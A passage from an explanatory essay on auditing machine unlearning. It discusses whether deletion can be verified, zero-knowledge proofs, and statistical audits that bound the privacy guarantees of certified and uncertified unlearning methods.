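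Thudi and colleagues conclude that unlearning is "only well-defined at the algorithmic level". On this view, an auditor can verify only that a company ran a particular procedure, and has to inspect the procedure to do so. This is a strong objection to any definition that requires only that retraining could have produced the parameters. It is weaker against the (α, β) guarantee, which compares probabilities, because even if the datasets with and without the deleted data can both produce a model, one may be far more likely to produce it than the other.

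Thudi and colleagues anticipate this reply. They show that a company could choose batches with altered probabilities, so that the distributions match as well. But the company would then be using a different training algorithm, and the guarantee applies to an algorithm fixed in advance. Either way, as Thudi and colleagues conclude, certified methods also need a check of what the company ran, because a proof about a certified method is of no use to Anna if the company ran something else.

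Cryptography may let an inspector make the check without being given the data. *zkUnlearner* (2025) proposes zero-knowledge proofs, which let someone prove to a verifier that they carried out a computation correctly, without revealing its inputs. It also adds defences against two known forging methods.

Another approach is to change the definition of unlearning. *Machine Unlearning via Information Theoretic Regularization* (2025) calls definitions based on retraining "generally not auditable" and proposes testing whether a model's outputs are statistically independent of the information to be removed. It proves that if they are independent and the loss of usefulness is limited, the result is close to what retraining would produce.

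### An audit of certified and uncertified methods

An auditor who can run the company's procedure needs far fewer runs if each one tests many records. *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms* sets aside 4,500 training images from CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes. In each run, the auditor picks half of them at random, trains on those and the remaining data, then unlearns the chosen half. The auditor then tries to guess from the unlearned model which images were in that half.

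Retraining uses none of the 4,500 images, so guesses based on a retrained model would be right only by chance. The auditor can therefore calculate the false-alarm rate instead of measuring it. With 20 images, for instance, the chance of naming the right ten is 1 in 184,756. A test that always succeeded would show that α is at least about 12.

The audit covered four methods that have no valid guarantee for the networks tested. The table gives its lower bounds on α for three of them, with 95% confidence. The bounds come from ten test runs, after 50 runs to prepare the attack. The Shakespeare model predicts the next character of text in the plays, and the deleted data are the lines of particular roles.

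| Method | CIFAR-100, random images | CIFAR-100, mostly separate classes | Shakespeare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newton-style correction, then noise | 142.5 | 10 | 4.18 |
| Training to do worse on the deleted data, then fine-tuning | 79.5 | 86 | 0.17 |
| Fine-tuning on the remaining data only | 81.5 | 84 | 16.06 |

The Newton-style method's proof holds only for convex losses, which neural networks don't have. On random images, the method did worse than every method presented without a guarantee. The second method's low Shakespeare figure shows only that this attack found almost nothing.

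The method missing from the table alternates ordinary training on the remaining data with steps that make the model worse on the deleted data. When the classes were mostly separate, its bound was 0 with those steps at their most frequent and 66 at their least frequent.

The published formula compares two unlearned models with each other, so its bounds are about half as large as those from a direct comparison with retraining. It also applies only to claims with β = 0, and at these settings even a β of 10⁻¹⁰ makes it useless. Most certificates allow a positive β, so the published figures do not strictly refute a claim such as α = 1 with β = 10⁻⁵. The direct comparison accounts for β and would refute that claim.

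By the audit's formula, a bound of 79.5 corresponds to being right about 66% of the time on the 3,000 images for which the auditor made a guess. Bounds this large therefore don't mean that the attack identified nearly every image, because evidence from many guesses adds up. The bound also applies to deleting 2,250 images at once, and spread evenly over them, it comes to only about 0.035 per image. A method can therefore fail badly as a guarantee for a group and still expose most of its members only a little. How much that failure matters depends again on whether the guarantee should cover the group or each person.

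### What passing an audit shows

Two certified methods passed the same audit. One was the noisy fine-tuning from *Certified Unlearning for Neural Networks*, which two of the audit's three authors had helped develop. The other was rewind-to-delete, which retrains from an earlier version of the model and adds noise at the end. For noisy fine-tuning, the lower bound stayed near zero in every setting tested, including one with a claimed α of 100,000.

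The last result shows that passing the audit can prove very little. A claimed α of 100,000 gives no meaningful guarantee, yet the audit found no sign of failure. The auditor used six batches of 750 images and 100 runs for this method. By the audit's formula, even perfect guesses in every run would have demonstrated an α of only about 3.2.

Simpler problems allow a closer comparison. For one certified method with a convex loss, an audit using 200,000 test models gave lower bounds of 0.29 for a claimed α of 5 and 2.3 for a claimed α of 100. The true value could lie anywhere between the lower bound and the claim, because the audit can't distinguish an overly cautious proof from a weak attack.

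An audit can refute a guarantee with one successful test on one dataset. Only a proof can establish the guarantee, because it must hold for every possible test, dataset and forget set, including the most unusual records. Benarroch and colleagues split one person's records among several requests and found that the pattern of requests also matters. The 2026 audit chose its forget sets at random, without looking at any model, so passing it is no evidence that the guarantee holds for adaptive requests.

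### Auditing the records that stay

Most audits test only whether the deleted records are gone. Gu, He and Chen (2025), in *Auditing Approximate Machine Unlearning for Differentially Private Models*, also test the records that stay. They start with a model trained under differential privacy and measure each record's risk as the attack's detection rate divided by its false-alarm rate. After the deletion, the logarithm of this ratio should remain below the promised ε for each record that stays, and the risk should at least fall for each deleted record.

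An accurate version of the attack typically trains 512 models and takes about 4.8 hours per image on a graphics processor. Gu and colleagues train only two models, one with the image and one without, and observe how each responds to many flipped, rotated and shifted copies of it. This cuts the time by 88.3% with similar accuracy.

They found that most of the approximate methods they tested did not protect the deleted records adequately, and that some increased the risk to records that stayed. A small fraction of each group became easier to identify. Estimates for individual records are noisy, so some would rise by chance even if nothing had changed. Their minimum test for deleted records is also lenient, because a method can pass by lowering the risk slightly, even if the risk remains far above what retraining would give.

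There is a good theoretical reason to expect harm to the people whose records remain. Differential privacy covers further computation only if that computation doesn't use the data again, and many approximate unlearning methods continue training on the remaining records without noise. The original guarantee then no longer applies to those people, even if the deletion succeeds. Gu and colleagues conclude that the unlearning step has to be differentially private too.
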